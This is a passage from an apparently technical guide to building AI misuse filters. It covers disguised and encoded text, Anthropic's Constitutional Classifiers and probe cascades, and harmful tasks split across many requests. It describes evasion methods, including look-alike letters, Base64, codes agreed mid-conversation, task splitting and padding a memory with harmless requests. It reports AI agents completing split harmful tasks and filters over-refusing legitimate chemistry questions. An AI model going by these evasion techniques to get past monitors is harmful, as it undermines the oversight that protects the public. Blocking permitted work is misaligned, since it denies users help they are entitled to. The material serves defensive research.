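If a filter misses 10% of 300 texts it should block, its true miss rate is probably between 7% and 14%. If it blocks 2% of 1,000 texts it should allow, its true false positive rate is probably between about 1.3% and 3.1%. These sizes are realistic, since PolyGuardPrompts has about 280 harmful answers in each language and IndicGuard has 1,964 test items in each. The smaller sets can reveal only large problems, because a filter that catches all 50 of the native speakers' texts could still have a true miss rate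 of 6%.

The harmless texts should include everyday sentences and long requests with several parts. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists several public test sets, including PolyGuardPrompts and MultiJail. These cover harm in general, so testing a topic filter also requires texts about its topic.

Native speakers should check the translations. In MultiJail, the set that Zhang and colleagues used, native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. A bad translation can make a correct label look like a miss, so a gap of three or four percentage points between English and another language may come from the translations. The speakers should read the filter's apparent errors and a random sample of the rest. Checking only the apparent errors saves time but makes the filter look better than it is, because nobody finds the bad translations that counted in its favour.

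The results should give the miss rate and false positive rate for each language, with the number of texts each rate is based on. If a filter misses too much harmful text in one language but rarely blocks harmless text, a lower threshold for that language may help, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that they haven't tested this. If both rates are high, as they are for HaloGuard's answer filter in Hindi, the filter needs better training data.

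Until that data is available, an operator with a cascade can send everything in that language straight to the second tier, after testing that tier in the language too. In the earlier cascade example, if Hindi requests sent another 2% of traffic to the second tier, the average cost per request would rise from 5 units to about 7.

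## Handling encoded and disguised characters

A reader is unlikely to notice if "ibuprofen" is typed with a Cyrillic *o* instead of a Latin one. But computers give the two letters different code numbers, so a keyword list no longer finds the word, and other kinds of filter may not recognise it either. Normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before classification, undoes many such changes with little computation, but it can't undo those its designers didn't anticipate.

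### Why a small change confuses a classifier

Most classifiers read text as tokens rather than individual letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens using a vocabulary built by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large collection of text. A common word becomes a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into fragments. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts 613 characters of English into 128 tokens. After a simple encoding, the same passage takes 294 tokens, so the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1.

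A classifier trained on ordinary text has rarely seen these fragments in this order and has learned little about what they mean together. The protected model, however, can often still understand the message. Embedding filters have a similar problem, because encoded requests can have embeddings close to those of harmless text. That is why Reflex-Guard caught few encoded requests until it decoded them.

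Using a larger model as the filter helps less than expected. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Chinese characters from similar-looking parts. People recognised 99% of the altered characters, even without context. The researchers then had 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, look for hateful and abusive posts in the original and altered text. The alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. Warning the models about altered characters preserved only one or two more correct verdicts in every hundred.

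Some of the verdicts that changed were probably close calls. The models lost 24% of their correct verdicts, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong verdicts became right. The two people who labelled each post also often disagreed at first.

### Standard forms and look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of characters, sets out rules for normalisation in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). One form, NFC, merges different ways of storing the same character, such as *é* as one character or as *e* plus an accent. A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that have the same basic meaning but may look different, such as wide and ordinary letters. It therefore converts many decorative alphabets back to ordinary letters.

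NFKC can also destroy information. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and 1¼ cups into 11/4 cups. The Unicode Consortium warns that such forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The filter should therefore normalise its own copy of the text and leave the assistant's copy unchanged. Ordinary English and most program code are not damaged, because they mainly use the 128 basic ASCII characters, which none of the forms change.

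Neither form replaces the Cyrillic *o*, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes software for checking transcriptions, says the same of look-alikes in general. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) has a table for look-alikes that assigns each character a prototype. A program separates accents from letters, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and separates the accents again. If two strings give the same result, called a skeleton, they look alike.

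Skeletons are for comparing names, such as checking whether a new web address imitates an existing one. They make poor input for a classifier because the table changes ordinary text. For example, it turns the digit 1 into the letter *l*, so "1 egg" becomes "l egg". The table can also change between versions. A developer's blog post, paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts it at about 6,565 entries. Because the table and NFKC convert those 31 characters differently, the order in which they are applied can affect the result.

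A topic filter needs a shorter table of letter replacements. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-written text, uses one for Cyrillic, Greek, wide and decorative letters. Applying even that table everywhere would garble genuine Russian and Greek, so a multilingual filter should replace letters only in words that mix alphabets or in messages written mostly in Latin letters. Removing invisible characters can also damage genuine text. In Persian, for example, an invisible character distinguishes the word for "a letter" from the word for "names of".

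*DeBERTa-ConPara* first normalised both the training data and the text to be classified. Normalising only the text to be classified gave better protection, because the classifier learns to handle disguised text from disguised training examples.

### What normalisation recovered in a Polish filter

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) measures how much normalisation helps a small Polish classifier that labels text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The normaliser replaces look-alike letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged, and adding it required no retraining.

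In one test, 520 Polish prompts were disguised in six ways. The table gives macro F1, the average F1 score across the five categories, and the share of predictions that changed when the text was disguised. Without disguise, macro F1 was 0.496.

| Disguise | Macro F1, not normalised | Macro F1, normalised | Changed, not normalised | Changed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
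| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the disguises lowered macro F1 by about 9 points, and normalisation recovered 6.9 of those points. When several disguises occurred together, which an operator should expect from a determined sender, normalisation recovered only about half of the loss. The team chose not to restore missing accents because the classifier worked almost as well without them.

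The classifier's training data included look-alike letters, digits in place of letters and missing accents. Before normalisation, it lost 1 to 8 points on these, compared with 9 on added spaces and 20 on repeated letters, neither of which was in the training data. This fits the advice to train on disguised examples, although some disguises may be harder than others.

Only four of the 520 prompts counted as vulgar, so one or two changed verdicts in that category can move macro F1 noticeably. The shares of changed predictions are more reliable because each is calculated from 2,600 predictions. Since that is five predictions per prompt, the shares aren't comparable with a label flip rate per text. The test contained no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether normalisation causes false positives.

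Górski and colleagues call their measurement "a partly closed loop" because the normaliser reverses changes they made themselves. The measurement shows that the defence works against disguises the team could generate, but it provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against someone who studies the filter and invents a new disguise.

### Decoding common formats

Some formats, such as Base64, replace every character. Base64 writes any data, including text and images, as letters, digits and a few symbols. Programs often use it, and standard software can decode it.

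A filter first has to recognise what to decode. The word "soup" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes of nonsense, so the filter should keep a decoded version only if it is readable text.

A sender may also encode the text more than once. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, recommends running the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result after each round. The operator should limit the number of rounds and the size of the output, because a small compressed file can expand into an enormous one.

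In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding step to Llama Guard and also trained the guard on requests altered to evade filters. The combination stopped 94% of 18,790 such requests, compared with 58% for the best existing guard in the test. Removing only the decoder lowered the rate by 18.6 percentage points, and removing only the extra training lowered it by 34.7. The decoder reverses only three forms of disguise, all among those the researchers set out to stop, so this result has the same weakness as Baszta's.

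Adding more decoders doesn't solve the problem, because people can always invent another code. They can even define one during the conversation, and then a decoder only works if it has the mapping that the sender and the model agreed on. In its instructions for decoding disguised answers, part of its work on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic asks for such mappings to be written out, because the model doing the decoding doesn't see the original request. Theorists have proved that no filter can cover every possible encoding, as discussed later.

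### Classifying both versions

Normalisation, which converts text to standard form, sometimes makes a text look more harmless to a classifier. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) reports that an OpenAI moderation model changed its verdict on 385 of 18,373 sentences written by internet users (2.1%) after they were normalised. The share flagged rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. These figures imply that about 250 sentences gained a flag and about 135 lost one.

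A filter that checked only the standard form would have let those 135 through. Classifying both versions and acting on the higher score is safer, and would have flagged about 8.4% of these sentences. The study doesn't show how many of the extra flags were correct, so an operator should remeasure the false positive rate after adding the second check and may need to raise the threshold.

Checking both the original and normalised versions of every message roughly doubles the classifier's work. Normalisation leaves most ordinary English messages unchanged, so the filter can skip the second check for those.

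### What to do with text the filter can't read

A filter can often detect encoded text without being able to decode it. Zychlinski and Kainan divide the number of characters by the number of tokens and flag texts that fall below a threshold of roughly 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the tokeniser. This takes almost no extra computation, because the protected model has to tokenise the text anyway. They tested four tokenisers on about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 encoded versions, and accuracy was above 99% for every tokeniser and encoding.

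Blocking everything this method flags would still stop many harmless requests. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% on four of the five encodings, which suggests that the same harmless prompts caused most of the errors each time. Those errors would affect about 0.8% of the harmless prompts, so a service that handles 10 million requests a day would wrongly block about 80,000 of them.

False positives could be more common in real traffic, because all the harmless prompts in the test were in English. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token, as encoded English does, so Zychlinski and Kainan needed a second tokeniser to tell them apart from it. They didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

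Program code is also difficult to classify because it often contains access keys, embedded images and hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. These look like encoded messages, but a hash contains no sentence to decode. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a related filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. The filter also did poorly against attacks written in readable language, so it can't replace a topic filter.

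Systems that send suspicious text to a stronger classifier wrongly block far fewer harmless requests than systems that block it immediately. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies on skill files, which are instructions that programmers download for AI coding assistants. They used 530 patterns that match risky commands, encoded content and other warning signs, and tested three designs on 150 harmful files and 1,500 harmless ones.

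| Design | Harmful files caught | Harmless files flagged | Files sent to a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block any file that matches a pattern | 90% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Send the matching passages to a language model | 77% | 1.1% | 540 |
| Send every file to a language model | 80% | 1.8% | 1,650 |

Most of the second design's remaining false positives came from Base64 in code examples and documentation. Escalation also added misses, because the language model cleared some harmful files that the patterns had flagged. The patterns cover much more than encoding, so the table doesn't show the error rates for a policy that covers only unreadable text.

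The supermarket can be strict about encoded text because its customers have little reason to send any to a cooking assistant. The assistant can ask them to retype the question in ordinary words, which takes an honest customer a few seconds. It should still accept unusual spelling and mixed alphabets. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as harmful in itself, since dialect, creative typography and typing mistakes can all look odd.

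A coding assistant can't ask programmers to retype their access keys, so it should escalate them to the second tier. In the earlier cascade example, escalating another 0.8% of traffic would raise the average compute per request from 5 units to 5.8. The second tier needs to be about as good at deciphering text as the protected model. A weaker one would have to judge the text by its appearance, as the first tier already has.

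Some text will defeat the second tier as well. Much of it, including most hashes and keys, is harmless because the protected model can't read it either. The operator could ask the protected model in a separate call to write out the message in plain words, then classify the result. But the model may refuse or make a mistake, so a failed attempt doesn't prove the text is harmless. For biological weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic, an operator may reasonably block long unreadable passages in requests that have no obvious need for them.

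For a coding assistant, it makes more sense to let encoded or disguised text through and check the answer, which is often in plain language even when the request isn't. A sender can ask for a disguised answer too, but models tend to be less accurate when they write encoded text, and a classifier that sees both the request and the reply can use the request to help interpret the reply.

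## Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented attempt to build a filter that withstands deliberate evasion. The company described one version in 2025 and another in 2026, and published how much compute they use and many of their failures. The first version judged requests and answers separately, while the second judges them together and uses much less compute.

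### A constitution with two lists

For the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote a constitution with a list of harmful subjects and a list of harmless ones. The published example concerns chemical weapons, and its harmful list covers obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, batteries and water treatment. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier isn't meant to stop them. The supermarket could likewise put tax questions on the harmless list for its medical filter.

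The harmless list improves recall and reduces false positives. Adding the training data generated from it made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping jailbreaks. Without that data, a classifier tends to give high scores to harmless chemistry too, so the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false positives, which lets more harmful text through.

A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category and then answered them. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would otherwise have entered the data as examples of harmful answers. Anthropic then varied the language and style of the examples. At a fixed false positive rate, recall generally rose with more data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers.

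Poor examples can make a classifier worse. Anthropic advises builders to check that each machine-written jailbreak gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. It used a similar check on its reworded test requests. If the answers to the original and the reworded request had too little in common, it assumed the meaning had changed and dropped the rewording.

The classifiers are language models with extra training. Starting from a model that had only learned to predict text worked better than starting from a finished chatbot. Anthropic suspects a chatbot's safety training interferes. For example, a chatbot may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, but this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

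### Separate classifiers for requests and answers

Before the model answers, the request classifier reads everything the user has sent. It also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the code is for, because the answer classifier reads only the answer and couldn't decode it.

After every token, the answer classifier produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. This lets the user read the answer as the model writes it, but the classifier may act too late. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7% when they could read the whole answer. But that figure includes 117 attempts (1.17% of the total) in which harmful material would already have appeared by the time the answer classifier acted. A test that used only finished answers would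 have counted these as blocked.

### What the first version achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype with very low thresholds for blocking. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

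In a sample of the participants' attempts, 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training but no classifiers. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 14% is surprisingly low for skilled people. Anthropic thinks many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter, so even an unprotected model wouldn't have given the forbidden details.

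For the next test, Anthropic built the classifiers from a smaller model, extended the harmless list and reset the thresholds. Anthropic reported that the success rate of machine-written jailbreak attempts fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This increase, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

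The effect was larger for chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of those in a standard exam set but 26% of those in a harder set written for postgraduates. Among real users' chemistry questions, they blocked a further 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times the increase for traffic as a whole. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes may have come from the small classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

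The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a rule about chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons, false positives rose to about 1.74% of traffic. Reports of a filter's false-positive rate should therefore state which rule it enforced.

The public challenge in February 2025 added about 3,700 hours of attempts. Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough detail. Without that grader, someone with harmful plans would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked.

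### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs good help with nearly all of them. Anthropic illustrated this with a simple model. Someone with a detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with a half-detailed answer completes it 50% of the time. Based on the prototype's most successful tester, the model assumes that 60% of answers are detailed and 40% half-detailed. The chance of completing a step is then

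0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The filter reduces the chance that a 50-step process succeeds from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰), a factor of roughly 36,000.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If the person can retry each step once with the same chance of success, the figures become 88% without the filter and 7% with it, which differ by a factor of only about 13. Anthropic says that people could recover from some errors by asking more questions, and it presents the model only as an illustration.

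### The exchange classifier

Outside testers also influenced the design of the second version. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that findings by the two government institutes led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them. The basic weakness of judging answers alone is that some answers can't be understood without the request.

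If the cooking assistant writes "two now, and two more after six hours", a classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish instructions for folding bread dough from instructions for taking painkillers. Lowering the classifier's threshold would block the answer in both cases.

The exchange classifier, which Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaces the two separate classifiers. It reads the conversation and then the answer, updating its score after each token. If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops. The same sentence can now get a low score after a question about dough and a high one after a question about a headache.

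With the exchange classifier, serious failures per attempt fell by more than half in tests with paid volunteers, but it needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced. Requests make up most of the text a filter reads. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from 2025, the input averaged 19,323 tokens and the answer 607.

### Adding a cascade

Anthropic next built a cascade by putting an exchange classifier that needs less computation in front of the larger one. The cascade used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and serious failures were no more common. Most of the remaining computation went to running a separate language model on all traffic, which a probe can avoid.

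Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already tested probes as a first stage in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. For illustration, they assumed that a simple probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the protected model, and a large separate classifier 25% as much. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the average cost is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5% of the cost of running the protected model.

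In their tests, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request also did worse than the smallest language model they tried, because a dangerous passage may be a small part of a long text. A probe that used the highest value of a short moving average of its scores performed about as well as classifiers that use 2% to 9% as much compute as the protected model.

### How the probe computes its score

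As the protected model processes token *t*, it produces activations in each of its layers. The probe in the 2026 system joins them into one long list of numbers, *a*ₜ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z*ₜ = *v* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *v* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. A positive score *z*ₜ suggests harm, and a negative one suggests no harm. The function σ turns the score into a probability of harm, so a score of 3 means about 95% and a score of −4 means about 2%.

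Scores for single tokens jump around. During training, the probe therefore uses the average over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ *z*ₜ₋ₖ, for *k* from 0 to *M* − 1

Anthropic got the best results with *M* around 16. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25 and the answer continues. If 16 tokens in a row each score 2, the average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, even though no single token scored as high as 8.

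On live traffic, the system uses an exponential moving average instead:

*e*ₜ = *αz*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*e*ₜ₋₁

The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. This works much the same way, but the system has to store only one number instead of the last 16.

Probes need very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes on Google's models that outperformed language models used as classifiers, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

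### Sparing harmless openings

Training data contain one label for each exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety before one of them turns to something dangerous. If training counts every token equally, the shared paragraph appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless", so the best score the probe can give it is 50%. A threshold below that would stop both answers before anything dangerous appeared.

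The 2026 probe avoids this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. Let *ℓ*ₜ be the usual penalty at token *t*: −ln σ(*z̄*ₜ) if the exchange is harmful, and −ln(1 − σ(*z̄*ₜ)) if it is harmless. The loss is

loss = Σ *w*ₜ*ℓ*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

Both sums run over every token *s* from token *M* to the end of the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ* controls how uneven the weights are. A very small *τ* puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one makes the weights nearly equal. Anthropic set *τ* to 1.

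In an invented example with three tokens, the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3. The table shows the loss for each possible label.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In the first row, the probe works as intended. Equal weights still give a large loss, nearly all of it from the opening, so further training would raise the opening's scores. With the probe's own weights, the opening adds almost nothing to the loss, so training barely changes its scores.

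The second row shows the opposite case, a single false alarm. It stops a live answer however well the probe scored the other tokens, and the uneven weights make the loss about three times as large as equal weights do. Giving every token a low score doesn't avoid the loss either. If all three tokens of a harmful exchange scored −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4.

Smoothing and uneven weights each reduced the number of successful jailbreaks, and using both worked best. Reading all the model's layers also helped. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work Anthropic hadn't used for training, the finished probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

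### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Combining two classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic compared how pairs of classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The rankings from a text classifier built from Haiku were closer to those from a smaller text classifier than to those from the probe. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier also stopped many more jailbreaks than adding the smaller text classifier did.

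Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose two classifiers give harmful texts an average score of 2, their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Each alone misses 2.3% of harmful texts. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two scores has a standard deviation of

√((1 + *ρ*)/2)

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging the scores cuts misses only to 2.0%. With a correlation of 0.3, it cuts them to 0.7%.

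The final system works in this order. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a first threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −1, the combined score is 1.75, so with a threshold of 0 the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −5, the combined score is −1.15 and the system lets the answer continue.

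In a month of tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. The probe screens for harmful exchanges directly, whereas OpenAI's first tier screens for a topic.

The second stage can't catch anything the probe doesn't pass on. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a weak first stage may be the easier target, and that probes might do worse when people attack them directly. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. The later tests give this some support, since participants attacked a system whose first stage was a probe.

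The supermarket can't read the activations of a rented model, but it can choose two different kinds of classifier, such as an embedding filter and a guard model. It should score the same reworded medical questions with both and check whether they miss the same ones.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic tested its own rebuilt version of the 2025 system and the three later designs. A high-risk finding is a method that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

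| System | Relative computation | High-risk findings per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the best-supported result. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

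Refusals fell by about a third from the rebuilt 2025 system in the table to the last system, which refused slightly more traffic than the cascade before it. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample, in which the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant.

The last system's rate of high-risk findings is very uncertain because it is based on a single finding in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody in that bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, but one may still exist. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade version, according to a footnote in the 2026 paper. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission on all eight questions for each of three generations of its biology classifiers. The system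 took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programmes.

A good classifier also needs reliable software around it. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a bug was sending users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A filter protects only the traffic it runs on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the biology classifiers hadn't run on those chats for 11 months. Builders should therefore send test requests through the whole live system, by every route open to users and contractors.

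### What disguise costs the sender

Disguising a request or an answer can make the protected model less useful. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when nothing was disguised, 32.3% with one method of getting past the filter, and 49% with another.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first method therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, while the second removed about half. Someone who needs reliable help with dozens of steps would benefit little from the model under the first method but might still benefit a lot under the second.

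Lost accuracy shouldn't be treated as a fixed part of the protection, because it differs so much between two known methods. An untried method may reduce the model's accuracy even less. Anthropic draws the same conclusion. People also have a reason to look for such methods, because a disguise that preserves more of the model's ability is more useful to them. An operator should measure the loss again for every new jailbreak and every new model, and give more weight to the smallest loss than to the average.

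### Asking the model to check its own answer

A more recent method also uses the request and answer together, but only after the model has finished answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

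On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The first two figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both missed. The false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 filter refused, which would be far too high for blocking answers but is more acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

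## Catching tasks split across many requests

The customer with the kidney complaint never sends the cooking assistant a message that its filter should block. Retraining the filter to block questions about potassium would only prevent everyone else from getting facts about spinach and leeks.

The evidence comes from the messages taken together. Suppose one customer in 1,000 wants a kidney diet, and each of their messages is 20 times as likely to be about potassium as a message from anyone else. Each potassium question then multiplies the odds that the customer wants a kidney diet by 20.

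| Potassium questions from one customer | Chance that the customer wants a kidney diet |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 89% |

If a filter keeps no record of earlier messages, its estimate never rises above 2%. The other figures optimistically assume that the questions are independent. A student with nutrition homework might also ask three such questions in a row, so the true chance after three questions is below 89%. A system that looks for these patterns will sometimes flag the student.

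### How harmless the parts look

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav present DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. They wrote 101 outlines by hand, on subjects such as data theft and financial crime, and used software to turn them into detailed tasks. A language model then split each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers showed each one on its own to three guard models, which labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. Human labels for a sample of 150 parts matched the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so a more accurate guard would change few of the labels.

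The few flags that occur are of limited use. If a guard flags 3% of parts independently, a task with six parts has about a 17% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.97⁶). An operator who investigated every account with a single flag would still miss most of the tasks and would also investigate many harmless users.

The researchers then gave the tasks to seven agents. Six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the parts arrived one at a time, with the conversation cleared in between, they refused at least one part in 5.5% to 17% of tasks. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% when the tasks were whole.

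Most of the failures on split tasks happened because agents made mistakes operating the software. An operator shouldn't count these failures as protection, because the next model may not make the same mistakes. Clearing the conversation also meant that no agent could see the whole task, so the test doesn't show how well an agent with a memory would do. Nearly half the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records, so the results may not apply to biology.

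### Remembering earlier requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether keeping a memory of each user's requests makes split tasks easier to detect. They needed questions that a weak model without safeguards can't answer and a stronger model refuses, because otherwise a user would have no reason to split the task across requests to the stronger model. Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on hazardous knowledge, so that set couldn't be used to test a defence.

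The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 biology questions. A similar process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The researchers restrict access to the questions because of their content.

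Splitting made a large difference for the most cautious models. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. A weak model that put related questions to GPT-5 and combined the replies got 45% right. For models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often worked as well as splitting or better.

To test detection, Brown and colleagues labelled the parts of refused questions harmful and the parts of ordinary WMDP questions harmless. They report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on single parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the data raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Single requests therefore contained some evidence of harm, though the classifier may partly have learned that the two sets of questions differ in subject or difficulty.

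The simplest memory holds a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked when half of a user's requests were part of a harmful task. But real users ask about many things, and someone who expects monitoring can add harmless requests until the revealing ones drop out of the memory. The researchers therefore mixed requests from split tasks with harmless ones in varying proportions.

Their better design keeps the 30 requests with the highest harm scores, however old they are. In the cooking assistant, the potassium questions would stay in memory even if the customer asked 300 questions about pasta in between. Each time a new request arrives, a second model reads the stored requests and decides whether the user seems to be working on something harmful.

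| Model that judges | AUC for single requests | AUC with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after the extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger general model gained far more, probably because the task requires working out what 30 requests have in common. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 would still catch only about 21% of harmful users while flagging 1% of harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6%. On a service with a million users, flagging 1% of the harmless ones means flagging about 10,000 people. The researchers also found that adding enough harmless requests still raised false positives for every detector they tried.

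Harmless people who use the service heavily will send some suspicious-looking requests over time, which is also a problem for a limit on flags per account. An operator should therefore compare users with others who send about as many requests, and look for suspicious requests that could be parts of one task instead of counting them.

### Flagging at the right moment

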